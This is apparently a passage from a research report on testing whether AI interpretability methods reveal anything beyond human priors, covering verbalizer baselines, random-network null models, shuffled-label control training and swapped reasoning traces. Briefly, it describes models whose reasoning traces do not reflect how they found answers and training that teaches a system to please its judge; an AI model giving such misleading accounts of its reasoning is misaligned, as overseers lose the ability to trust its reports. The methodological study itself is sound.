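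Morris and colleagues let their observers see what each person had chosen, which gave them more information than a general description. An evaluator of AI systems can use both kinds of observer. One sees only the input and shows how well someone can guess from general knowledge, while the other has also studied many of the system's past outputs and shows what anyone could learn by watching it. If an explanation does better than the first observer's guess but not the second's, it may well be accurate, but the evaluator could have reached it without the explanation method.

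### Putting one model's activations into words

Some recent explanation methods use one language model, the verbalizer, to describe another, the target. As the target processes text, it produces activations, lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Researchers feed these activations into the verbalizer and ask it questions about them in ordinary language, hoping the answers will reveal what the target knows or is doing. But the verbalizer has learned from much the same text as the target, so it may be able to answer correctly from its own knowledge.

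Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes requires no such training and inserts a single activation into the verbalizer as it runs. One common benchmark, feature extraction, covers six types of fact. For example, the target might process a text about the United States, and the verbalizer must use the target's activations to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the text and the question, but no activations, as a prior-only baseline.

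With Llama 3, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64 accuracy. With Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68 and LIT scored 0.61. Patchscopes scored only 0.38 and 0.27, even though it produced one answer for every layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any of them was right.

The results behind the averages varied by question. With Llama 3, LIT beat the baseline on which position an athlete plays (0.66 against 0.59) and which sport (0.84 against 0.76), but lost on which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). All three differences were statistically significant. Someone who had tested only athletes would have seen LIT beat the baseline and might have trusted that result. The scoring also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because an answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model without LIT's training tends to give longer answers.

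The activations contain enough information for the verbalizer to recover the original text and then answer from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from the target's activations, then giving the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3. It scored 0.82 on currencies (LIT scored 0.79) and 0.76 on athletes' sports (LIT scored 0.84). LIT may not work this way, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

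### Why shuffling exposes the loop

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews for them, and trained the target on these texts. Each person had a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version of the data, the attributes fitted the names, so a person's name suggested their country. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows the results for country, with the averages for real facts in the top row.

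| What Llama 3 had to report | LIT | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts, average of six types | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Country of an invented person, fitting the name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Country of an invented person, shuffled | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Country of an invented person, wholly made up | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results on shuffled data show that LIT was mostly not reading the target's knowledge. An evaluator who tested only data in which the countries fitted the names would have concluded that it was, because LIT's score on that data was twice the baseline's, an excess of 0.36.

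Suppose the target was trained on shuffled data and learned that a man with a typically Irish name comes from Peru. A verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge will answer Peru, while one that guesses from the name will answer Ireland. In the unshuffled data, the man comes from Ireland, so both verbalizers answer correctly. In that case, the belief that names indicate origins has determined both the guess and the answer key. Shuffling changes what the target learns and the answer key, but not the verbalizer's belief, so a verbalizer that relies on this belief fails.

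LIT's accuracy dropped from 0.72 to 0.03. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target trained on shuffled data, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was still answering from the names. As Li and colleagues suggest, much of its earlier lead over the baseline probably came from LIT's training, which had taught it to give short answers.

The score of 0.00 on entirely made-up data is harder to interpret, since the verbalizer may have ignored the target's knowledge or been unable to produce words it had never seen. Shuffling avoids this ambiguity because every correct answer is still the name of a real country.

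The verbalizer named a country even though the activations it received may not have contained that information. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the made-up facts, but in a later experiment, a simple classifier they trained directly on activations named the right country only 18% of the time, with at most ten to choose from. The information may therefore have been faint or hard to read. That would not justify the verbalizer's answer, because a faithful description would have left the country out.

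An evaluator who can't train a target on shuffled facts can instead collect questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when each works alone, as Li and colleagues suggest. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it probably got information from them. Training a model on random preferences, or with random supervision, also separates the human prior from the truth.

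### Systems with nothing to explain

Li and colleagues also reversed this setup, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. The target's activations could not contain the answers, yet LIT gave the matching favourite food 45% of the time. The target here is a null model, a system that is known to lack what the evaluator is looking for and is analysed in the same way as the real one. If the method still appears to find it, the result must have come from something other than the null model.

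Johansson and colleagues used a similar idea with people. They showed 80 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Participants noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. The rest of the time, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking big eyes. The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices, using word frequencies and a statistical measure of meaning, and found very few differences. Some explanations of the real choices may still have been true, but a judge who saw only the words would have had little chance of telling which.

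In a famous 2009 neuroscience experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis they used tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar results in AI, where heat maps, classifiers trained on activations and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

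### Sparse autoencoders and automated scoring

Several of the most careful null-model tests concern sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a language model's activations into parts that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in activation space, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current text. The network's encoder calculates the strengths, and its decoder stores the directions. Training brings the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one concept, such as legal terminology.

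A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write and score the descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure. One copy of GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description. Another copy read the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

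This procedure tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the feature affects the language model's output or was learned in training. Some versions of the test can also give a perfect score to a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. If judges see only pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as perfectly as "pet", because every picture shows an animal. A score that also includes pictures of bears and flamingos, which don't activate the neuron, gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

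Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a check on the scoring formula. They made the labels for a correct concept too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell as it should. Only 5 of 18 formulas passed. The failures included a common shortcut, which tests a description on the strongest activations plus a random sample. With a lenient formula, a vague and familiar description can score well without evidence that the network learned the concept.

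### Random language models and partly random autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of a similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control in which every word received fresh random numbers each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the method does not give everything a high score.

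In the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also found that a measure based on how many different tokens activate a feature separated the two more clearly. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A language model can easily check a description like "the word *river*", so a feature this simple can earn a high score even though the network has learned nothing.

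Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In a second, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of at most about 37 degrees). In a third, they randomly set and froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine which texts activate each feature. The table compares fully trained autoencoders with the best of these baselines on four standard measures.

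| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that the sum reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the baselines' features even looked like abstract concepts, with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". But the near-tie on descriptions came from the soft baseline, in which only the decoder was restricted and the encoder could learn freely. The automated score tests only when a feature is active, which the encoder alone determines, so the near-tie mainly shows that the score doesn't depend on the decoder's directions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead,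 only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Scores on the other measures do improve with full training, though by small margins. In 30 comparisons across several models and layers, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reproducing activations in all 30, at detecting concepts in 21 and at changing facts in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders.

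A separate experiment gave them another reason to distrust the measures. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, which would usually be considered a success. But three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequently active ones, and the best found 43%.

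### Which null model to use

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, and Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the tool that analyses it. These comparisons answer different questions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should therefore report which null model they used. The table lists the main null models and what it would mean if each scored as well as the real one.

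| Null model | Meaning of an equal score |
|---|---|
| All of the language model's weights are random | The score does not depend on anything the model learned |
| The initial word vectors are trained and all later layers are random | The word vectors are enough to produce the score |
| The language model is trained and part of the autoencoder is random | The score does not depend on the random part |
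| The network is trained and the labels are shuffled | The method finds a pattern whatever the labels are |

Three experiments in the same paper show how much the choice of comparison matters. They use probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

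The third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations for place names, and the null model kept the trained word vectors but randomised the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but stayed higher after the trained ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The result for the word vectors supports the claim that the model contains geographical information, but only the difference between the trained and random layers supports the claim that the later layers work out locations.

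To check that such a difference is not luck, the evaluator repeats the analysis on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The p-value is small when null models rarely do as well as the real system. With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01. A small p-value does not mean that the difference is large, so the evaluator should also report its size. Many null models take little compute to make, since shuffling labels or randomising one block of a network does not require retraining the original system.

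Some measures do pass checks of this kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) proposes two for autoencoders trained on image models. Both use photographs in which people have labelled concepts, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. The first, a matching score, measures how well a small group of features reproduces the labels for each concept. The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one concept and measures whether the matching features switch on or off as they should. Both scores fell clearly, TAPAScore almost to zero, when Klotz and colleagues substituted an untrained autoencoder or random activations. Of three existing measures, one hardly changed, one passed on only one of the two image collections, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

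These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Klotz and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and the activations but did not test an image model with random weights, so their scores have passed a check like that of Korznikov and colleagues but have not yet faced one like that of Heap and colleagues. More importantly for circular evaluation, both scores define success as agreement with concepts that people labelled, so a feature that strongly affects the image model but has no human name receives no credit. If developers had used the same labels to train the system, its features could score well on both measures because of that training, and comparison with an untrained autoencoder would not reveal this.

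### When the baseline scores just as well

An explanation can be true even when a high prior-only baseline makes the test uninformative. If a car braked for a pedestrian, an outsider would guess the reason correctly, so a true explanation would have zero excess over the baseline. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) found something similar in people. In one condition of an experiment on judgement, participants' accounts of what had influenced them matched the measured influences, probably because they had used the same common theories about causes both to judge and to explain. Their explanations could therefore be accurate without any introspection.

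An evaluator who finds a high baseline should therefore change the test before rejecting the explanation. The most useful test cases are ones where the system might depart from common belief, such as its mistakes, unusual inputs and facts that most people would guess wrong. If the baseline's score falls on these cases but the explanation's score does not, the explanation contains information about the system.

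A high score on a random network also needs careful reading, because a random network may contain real structure. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation. Suppose each input x is a combination of many possible features, of which only a few are strong at any time:

x = Dz + noise

Here z lists the strengths of the features and D turns them into an input vector. A random layer multiplies the input by a random matrix W, which gives

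Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The output is still a combination of the same few strong features, now pointing in the directions WD. An autoencoder that finds these features in a random network has found something real, but the features come from the text, not from training. Heap and colleagues suggest, based on simulations, that random networks may even make such patterns more pronounced, but they leave open which effect explains the high scores. Similarly, BERT's early layers contain information about parts of speech, but little more of it than the random copies, which pass on what is already in the words.

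Even with a low baseline, the comparison can't always show which explanation is right. Suppose a network has two separate pathways, each sufficient on its own to produce the answer, and two explanations each name a different pathway as the cause. Both explanations could easily beat a prior-only baseline and every random network, since training produced both pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination and describes it as common in large networks. Adding more null models would not help to choose between the explanations. The evaluator has to intervene on each pathway separately and see what changes.

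## Retraining with the human prior removed or scrambled

Prior-only baselines and null models start from the finished system, so they cannot show how a human prior changed it during training. An evaluator can find this out through control training, which means retraining the system with the prior removed, scrambled or reversed and everything else unchanged.

The film-review study did part of this test by training one of its two networks without the annotators' marks. But the network trained with the marks gained both human knowledge about reviews and an extra training task. A third network, trained on randomly placed marks, would have had the extra task without the knowledge. Similarly, no agent in the Connect 4 study received equally frequent rewards for arbitrary concepts, so the faster learning may have come partly from having more rewards to learn from.

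### Four arms and three scores

In a full design, researchers train four versions of the system, called arms as in a medical trial. Suppose people have given each part of an input an importance score s between 0 and 1.

| Arm | What the system trains on | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real prior | s | The extra task and the human knowledge |
| Reversed prior | 1 − s | The extra task with the knowledge turned upside down |
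| Random values | Numbers drawn at random | The extra task only |
| No prior | No importance values | Neither |

For any score, the gain from using the prior then splits into two parts:

real − none = (real − random) + (random − none)

The first bracket is the effect of the prior's content, and the second is the effect of the training procedure. The split works only if the arms have the same data, starting weights and number of training steps. They also need the same amount of tuning, because adjusting the settings until the real arm does well gives it an advantage.

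The researcher must also decide how much of the prior to destroy. Replacing people's marks with random numbers destroys all of it. Shuffling the marks between examples keeps people's general habits, such as marking the middle of a picture, and destroys only the match between each mark and its example. If shuffled marks work as well as real ones and random numbers do not, the general habits were enough to produce the result.

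The researcher then scores every arm on task accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness. Faithfulness has to be measured by changing the input or the model, for example by deleting the words an explanation highlights, because agreement with human marks would measure plausibility a second time. The table lists five clear patterns and what each likely means.

| Task accuracy | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Likely meaning |
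|---|---|---|---|
| Highest with the real prior | Highest with the real prior | High with the real prior | The model uses the human concept, and the judge is right to approve |
| Equally raised by real, reversed and random values | Highest with the real prior | Similar in all arms | The procedure improved accuracy, and the content only moved the explanations towards people's taste |
| The same in all arms | Highest with the real prior | Lower with the real prior | Training has taught the system to please the judge |
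| The same in all arms | High in all arms | Low in all arms | The explanation method returns the human concept whatever the model learned |
| The same in all arms | High in all arms | High in all arms | The task data lead the model to the human concept without help |

### Visual cues that did not need to be right

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?". Models can often answer correctly from the question alone. If "no" is the usual answer to yes-or-no questions in the training data, a model can score well by answering "no" and ignoring the picture. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes this habit by changing which answers are common, so that "no" outnumbers "yes" in its training set and the reverse is true in its test set.

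Two methods from 2019 tried to break the habit by training models to rely on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. Both start from the sensitivity of an answer a to an image region, which the model represents as a list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on:

S(a, v) = ∂P(a)/∂v₁ + ∂P(a)/∂v₂ + …

P(a) is the probability the model gives to the answer, so S measures how much that probability responds to small changes in the region. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) penalises a model when it ranks regions by sensitivity in a different order from human attention maps. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) divides regions into influential and non-influential ones, and penalises a model when a non-influential region affects the correct answer more than an influential one. It also penalises a model when the region that most affects the correct answer affects wrong answers even more.

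Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 percentage points, apparently because the models had learned to use the right regions. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by giving the methods wrong cues. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. The last column is the rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and human attention maps, a measure of plausibility on which 1 is perfect agreement.

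| Cues used in training | HINT accuracy | SCR accuracy | HINT's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 0.102 |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 0.051 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% | 0.057 |

Of HINT's 8.1-point gain, 0.1 points came from the content of the cues and 8.0 from the training procedure. For SCR, the content contributed nothing. The HINT model trained on human cues and the one trained on wrong cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of test questions.

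Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT and SCR reduced accuracy on the training set from 84.0% to 73.9% and 75.9%, respectively. That weakened the tendency to answer "no", which helps on a test set where "yes" is more common. The results by type of question fit this account. On yes-or-no questions, HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 67.2% with reversed cues. On questions with a number as the answer, many of which require finding and counting objects, human cues raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On VQA v2, a related dataset in which the common answers are the same in training and test, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

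If regularization is enough, a method with no cues should also work. Shrestha and colleagues built one by adding a penalty that pushes the model's score for every possible answer towards zero:

loss = error(P, correct answer) + λ × error(P, 0)

P stands for the model's scores for all the answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies whether or not the model is right, and it contains no information about pictures. Using it on 1% of the training examples brought accuracy to 48.9%.

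The human cues had some effect on where the models' answers came from. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant to people. Models trained on human cues did better on this measure than those trained on wrong cues, but only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded. HINT comes close to the second pattern in the table of meanings, because the human content changed the explanations a little and the accuracy hardly at all. Random cues produced about half of the rise in agreement with people, so even the change in the explanations was partly an effect of the procedure. Shrestha and colleagues did not test faithfulness separately.

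Shrestha and colleagues point out that one can find examples in which a model relies on the relevant region, and others in which it answers correctly without doing so. A researcher who expects the model to rely on that region will tend to publish examples where it does, and a few such heat maps would have hidden these results.

### When the content of the marks matters

These results show that HINT and SCR did not make good use of human cues, but leave open whether another method could. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, added four training goals to the ordinary one. The model should answer correctly when shown only the marked regions, be uncertain when shown only the unmarked ones, have low sensitivity to unmarked regions, and have sensitivities that match the marks. They then ran the random arm Shrestha and colleagues recommended. The table shows accuracy on three datasets with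 one type of model. "Shifted" means that the common answers differ from those in training.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 71.4% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| No marks, random regions hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with real marks | 72.8% | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 69.7% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

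The gains vanish with random marks, so this time the content of the marks matters. Random marks even do worse than no marks at all, so part of the gap between real and random marks is harm done by the random ones. On shifted CLEVR-XAI, that gap is 10.5 points. The real marks' lead over the best arm without marks, 4.7 points, is a fairer measure of how much they helped.

However, not all of these marks record what people believe. The scenes in CLEVR-XAI are computer-generated, and its marks are exact outlines of the relevant objects. Only VQA-HAT records human attention, by having people sharpen parts of a blurred picture to answer a question. The lead on that dataset was 1.9 points. These results are therefore stronger evidence that correct information about relevant regions helps than that human opinion about them helps.

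Ying and colleagues also found that average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy across models trained on CLEVR-XAI (0.14 ± 0.19). They then grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful each explanation was in deletion tests. In the most faithful group, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the marks and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. In the least faithful group, agreement with the marks was essentially unrelated to whether the model was right. These are correlations, but they give evaluators a good reason to check faithfulness before interpreting plausibility.

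Choosing models by plausibility could have led to the wrong choice. Full VisFIS was the most accurate version on shifted CLEVR-XAI, but its explanations agreed with the marks less than those of the model trained without marks (0.23 against 0.29). A version trained only to match its sensitivities to the marks agreed with them most (0.37) but was about two points less accurate than full VisFIS.

"Right for the right reasons" metrics score a model on whether it relies on the marked regions and ignores the others. Researchers value them partly because a model that reasons correctly should cope better with unfamiliar data. Ying and colleagues tested this by predicting each model's accuracy on shifted data from its scores on ordinary data, and found that the metrics did not improve the predictions. Predictions from ordinary accuracy alone correlated 0.863 with the true accuracy. Adding the metrics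 lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852, and the best single metric reached 0.333 on its own. Ying and colleagues still regard the metrics as sensible goals but do not recommend them for predicting how well a model will generalise.

The accuracy tests may be part of the reason the real and random arms scored similarly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found that models can pass the usual shifted tests without relying on the relevant part of the picture. On a shifted version of GQA, one standard model answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but only 14.9% both correctly and with good grounding. If a test does not require a model to use the picture, similar accuracy in the two arms does not mean that using the picture is worthless.

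Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that makes shortcuts much harder. They kept each question but changed the object that determines the answer, such as turning a cat into a dog or a bird. The standard model's accuracy fell to 16.3%, and only 3.7% of its answers were correct without good grounding. When they retrained it on cleaner descriptions of the relevant objects, accuracy rose to 64.4%, and 61.4% of its answers were both correct and well grounded. The two versions scored almost the same on the original questions (40.1% and 41.7%). The edits were easy because the models received lists of object names and attributes instead of raw images; editing photographs would be harder. Still, anyone planning control training should first find a test that a model cannot pass without the concept in question.

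### Reasoning traces from the wrong problem

Developers also put priors into language models by training them on worked reasoning. The model learns to write a series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before its answer, and readers tend to treat the trace as an explanation. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the name "reasoning trace" because it suggests the text resembles the steps a person would take. Training a control model on correct answers paired with the wrong steps can test part of this view.

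Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They used A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal, and recorded every square it considered. They then trained a small language model on 500,000 mazes to write such a record, followed by a path. In a second version of the training data, they swapped the records between mazes, so each record described a search through a different maze but the final path was still correct. A third version had no records.

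They also ran a smaller version with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on a large body of text, using 50,000 mazes and traces in ordinary language. The table shows the share of mazes solved.

| Model and traces | Mazes of the training type | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
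| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, no traces | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In the small model, training on swapped traces produced the whole gain. A program that replays the steps found that 97.7% of the correct-trace model's solutions to mazes of the training type came after a valid trace, while none of the swapped-trace model's did. The swapped-trace model wrote out a search through a different maze and then gave the right path for the one it was given, so its trace cannot describe how it found the path.

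Mixing the two kinds of trace worked less well than using either alone. In a version with 50,000 mazes, accuracy first fell as the researchers swapped more of the traces, then rose until the model trained only on swapped traces matched or beat the original model. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct.

Two models can reach the same accuracy by different routes, so the model trained on correct traces may still use its steps. But the result does rule out a common argument, that the steps must describe the model's method because it does so much better when it writes them. Further training can weaken the link between steps and answers. When Valmeekam and colleagues took a model trained on correct traces and rewarded it only for correct paths, its accuracy on one type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions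 with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for Qwen3-8B as largely consistent with those for the small model, but the table supports this less well than they suggest. The proper baseline for swapped traces is the model trained on solutions alone, not the untrained model, which solved only 1.3% of mazes of the training type. Compared with training on solutions alone, swapped traces never helped much and sometimes hurt. Correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. The content of the traces therefore did matter in this larger model, at least for some mazes.

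Results on question answering are similarly mixed. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small language models to answer questions about a supplied text. One question was which other employer a man had while he worked at a university. A correct trace contains the relationship in time ("during") and the relevant fact. For the incorrect traces, the researchers used the wrong relationship and the wrong fact but kept the right answer.

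| Model and traces | CoTemp QA (events in time) | MARCO (web searches) | bAbI (short stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no traces | 60.3% | 3.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct traces | 52.9% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incorrect traces | 63.9% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no traces | 44.7% | 33.4% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, correct traces | 39.6% | 33.7% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, incorrect traces | 45.6% | 28.9% | 86.2% |

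Incorrect traces did best on CoTemp QA and correct ones on MARCO, while bAbI had no overall winner. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably improve answers, and the table supports this. But the content of the traces did make a difference in some tests. Correct traces beat incorrect ones by about five or six points on MARCO and by eight for Llama on bAbI. They also did better (82.0% against 79.3%) when the researchers repeated the CoTemp QA test with a larger Llama model.

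### Traces that people like and traces that work

If people judge a model by its trace, developers have a reason to train it on traces that people find clear. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether such traces also help the model most. They trained four models on CoTemp QA with four kinds of trace: the long, rambling output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, short summaries of that output, explanations written from it afterwards, and the rule-based correct traces described above. One hundred people, 25 for each kind, rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

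R1's own output gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but people liked it least. When asked whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, they gave it 3.31, against 4.29 for the explanations, 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the rule-based traces. They also found it far more demanding to read than the rule-based traces (4.65 against 2.31). The rule-based traces, which they rated highest, gave the lowest accuracy. The study's "faithfulness" ratings measure whether readers saw gaps in the reasoning or conflicts with the supplied facts, which this report calls plausibility.

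The study cannot show that clarity itself lowers accuracy, because the four kinds of trace also differ in length, style and source. Even so, it shows that a developer who picks training traces by how well people rate them may end up with a less accurate model whose output readers prefer. Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for readers separately from the traces used in training. That would avoid the loss of accuracy, but the separate explanations would still need to be tested for faithfulness.

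Work from 2026 has not settled how much the content of traces matters. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the swapping design to school mathematics, where a program can check the steps. It places swapped traces between real reasoning and filler (repeated tokens with no content). Filler has worked nearly as well as reasoning on an artificial task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but it does not seem to replace reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

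*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) considers whether a trace helps because it records useful facts and intermediate results, or because each extra token gives the model more computation before it must answer. The paper favours the first explanation for problems like those in training. It also warns that a researcher who shortens or lengthens a trace must check that the facts, operations and intermediate values stay the same, or the experimental conditions will differ in content as well as length.

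*EntroCoT* (2026) treats wrong steps before a right answer as a serious flaw in training data, and reports that models learn better from its filtered traces than from the full set. Filtering also changes the size and difficulty of a dataset, so the matching control is a random selection of the same size. Taken together, the evidence most likely means that the content of a trace matters more when its steps build on one another and the model can already use them. Evaluators should not rely on a result from one model and task to decide how to treat the traces of another.

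### Human concepts in a system that saw no human games

Few systems can serve as the experimental arm trained without human data, because most learn from human text, labels or demonstrations. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is an exception, as it began with random weights and trained only on games against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in the program's network.

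They defined a concept as a formula that assigns a number to any position, such as how safe the king is. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation, and the researchers wrote 116 more for features such as pins and forks. For each concept, they trained a probe to predict the number from the activations in one layer of the network, then tested it on 30,000 new positions. They restricted each probe to a weighted sum of relatively few activations, so that it could not easily work out a complicated concept for itself. They measured success by

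r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.

For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training, but by step 64,000 of a million it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Probes also got better from layer to layer at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained some probes on the raw description of the board instead of the network's activations, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board, so the network had partly computed them. A second training run gave very similar results.

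AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and the results of its own games, so if it represents a concept like king safety, the most likely reason is that the concept helps it win. Finding the same concept in a network trained to predict human moves would be weaker evidence that the concept is useful in chess. People who care about king safety choose moves that reflect it, so the network could learn the concept because it helps predict those moves, whether or not it helps win games.

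Training AlphaZero through self-play removes the human prior from the training data but not from the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues chose which concepts to look for, and they took their positions from human games. They failed to find some concepts, many of them involving pawns. This is somewhat reassuring, because a method that found every human concept would be suspect, though the limit on the number of activations may explain some of these failures. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched for AlphaZero concepts that human games lack and had grandmasters study them.

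Even when a probe succeeds, the network may represent a quantity that usually accompanies the human concept rather than the concept itself. The probe's largest errors on Stockfish's score are an example. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave such captures to the program's search, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account, so the network contains something close to the human score but not identical to it. The probe also does not show that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. Training the same network on human games would complete the comparison. If a concept were much easier to find in the network trained on human games than in AlphaZero, it would probably come partly from copying.

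### Cost, seeds and cheaper substitutes

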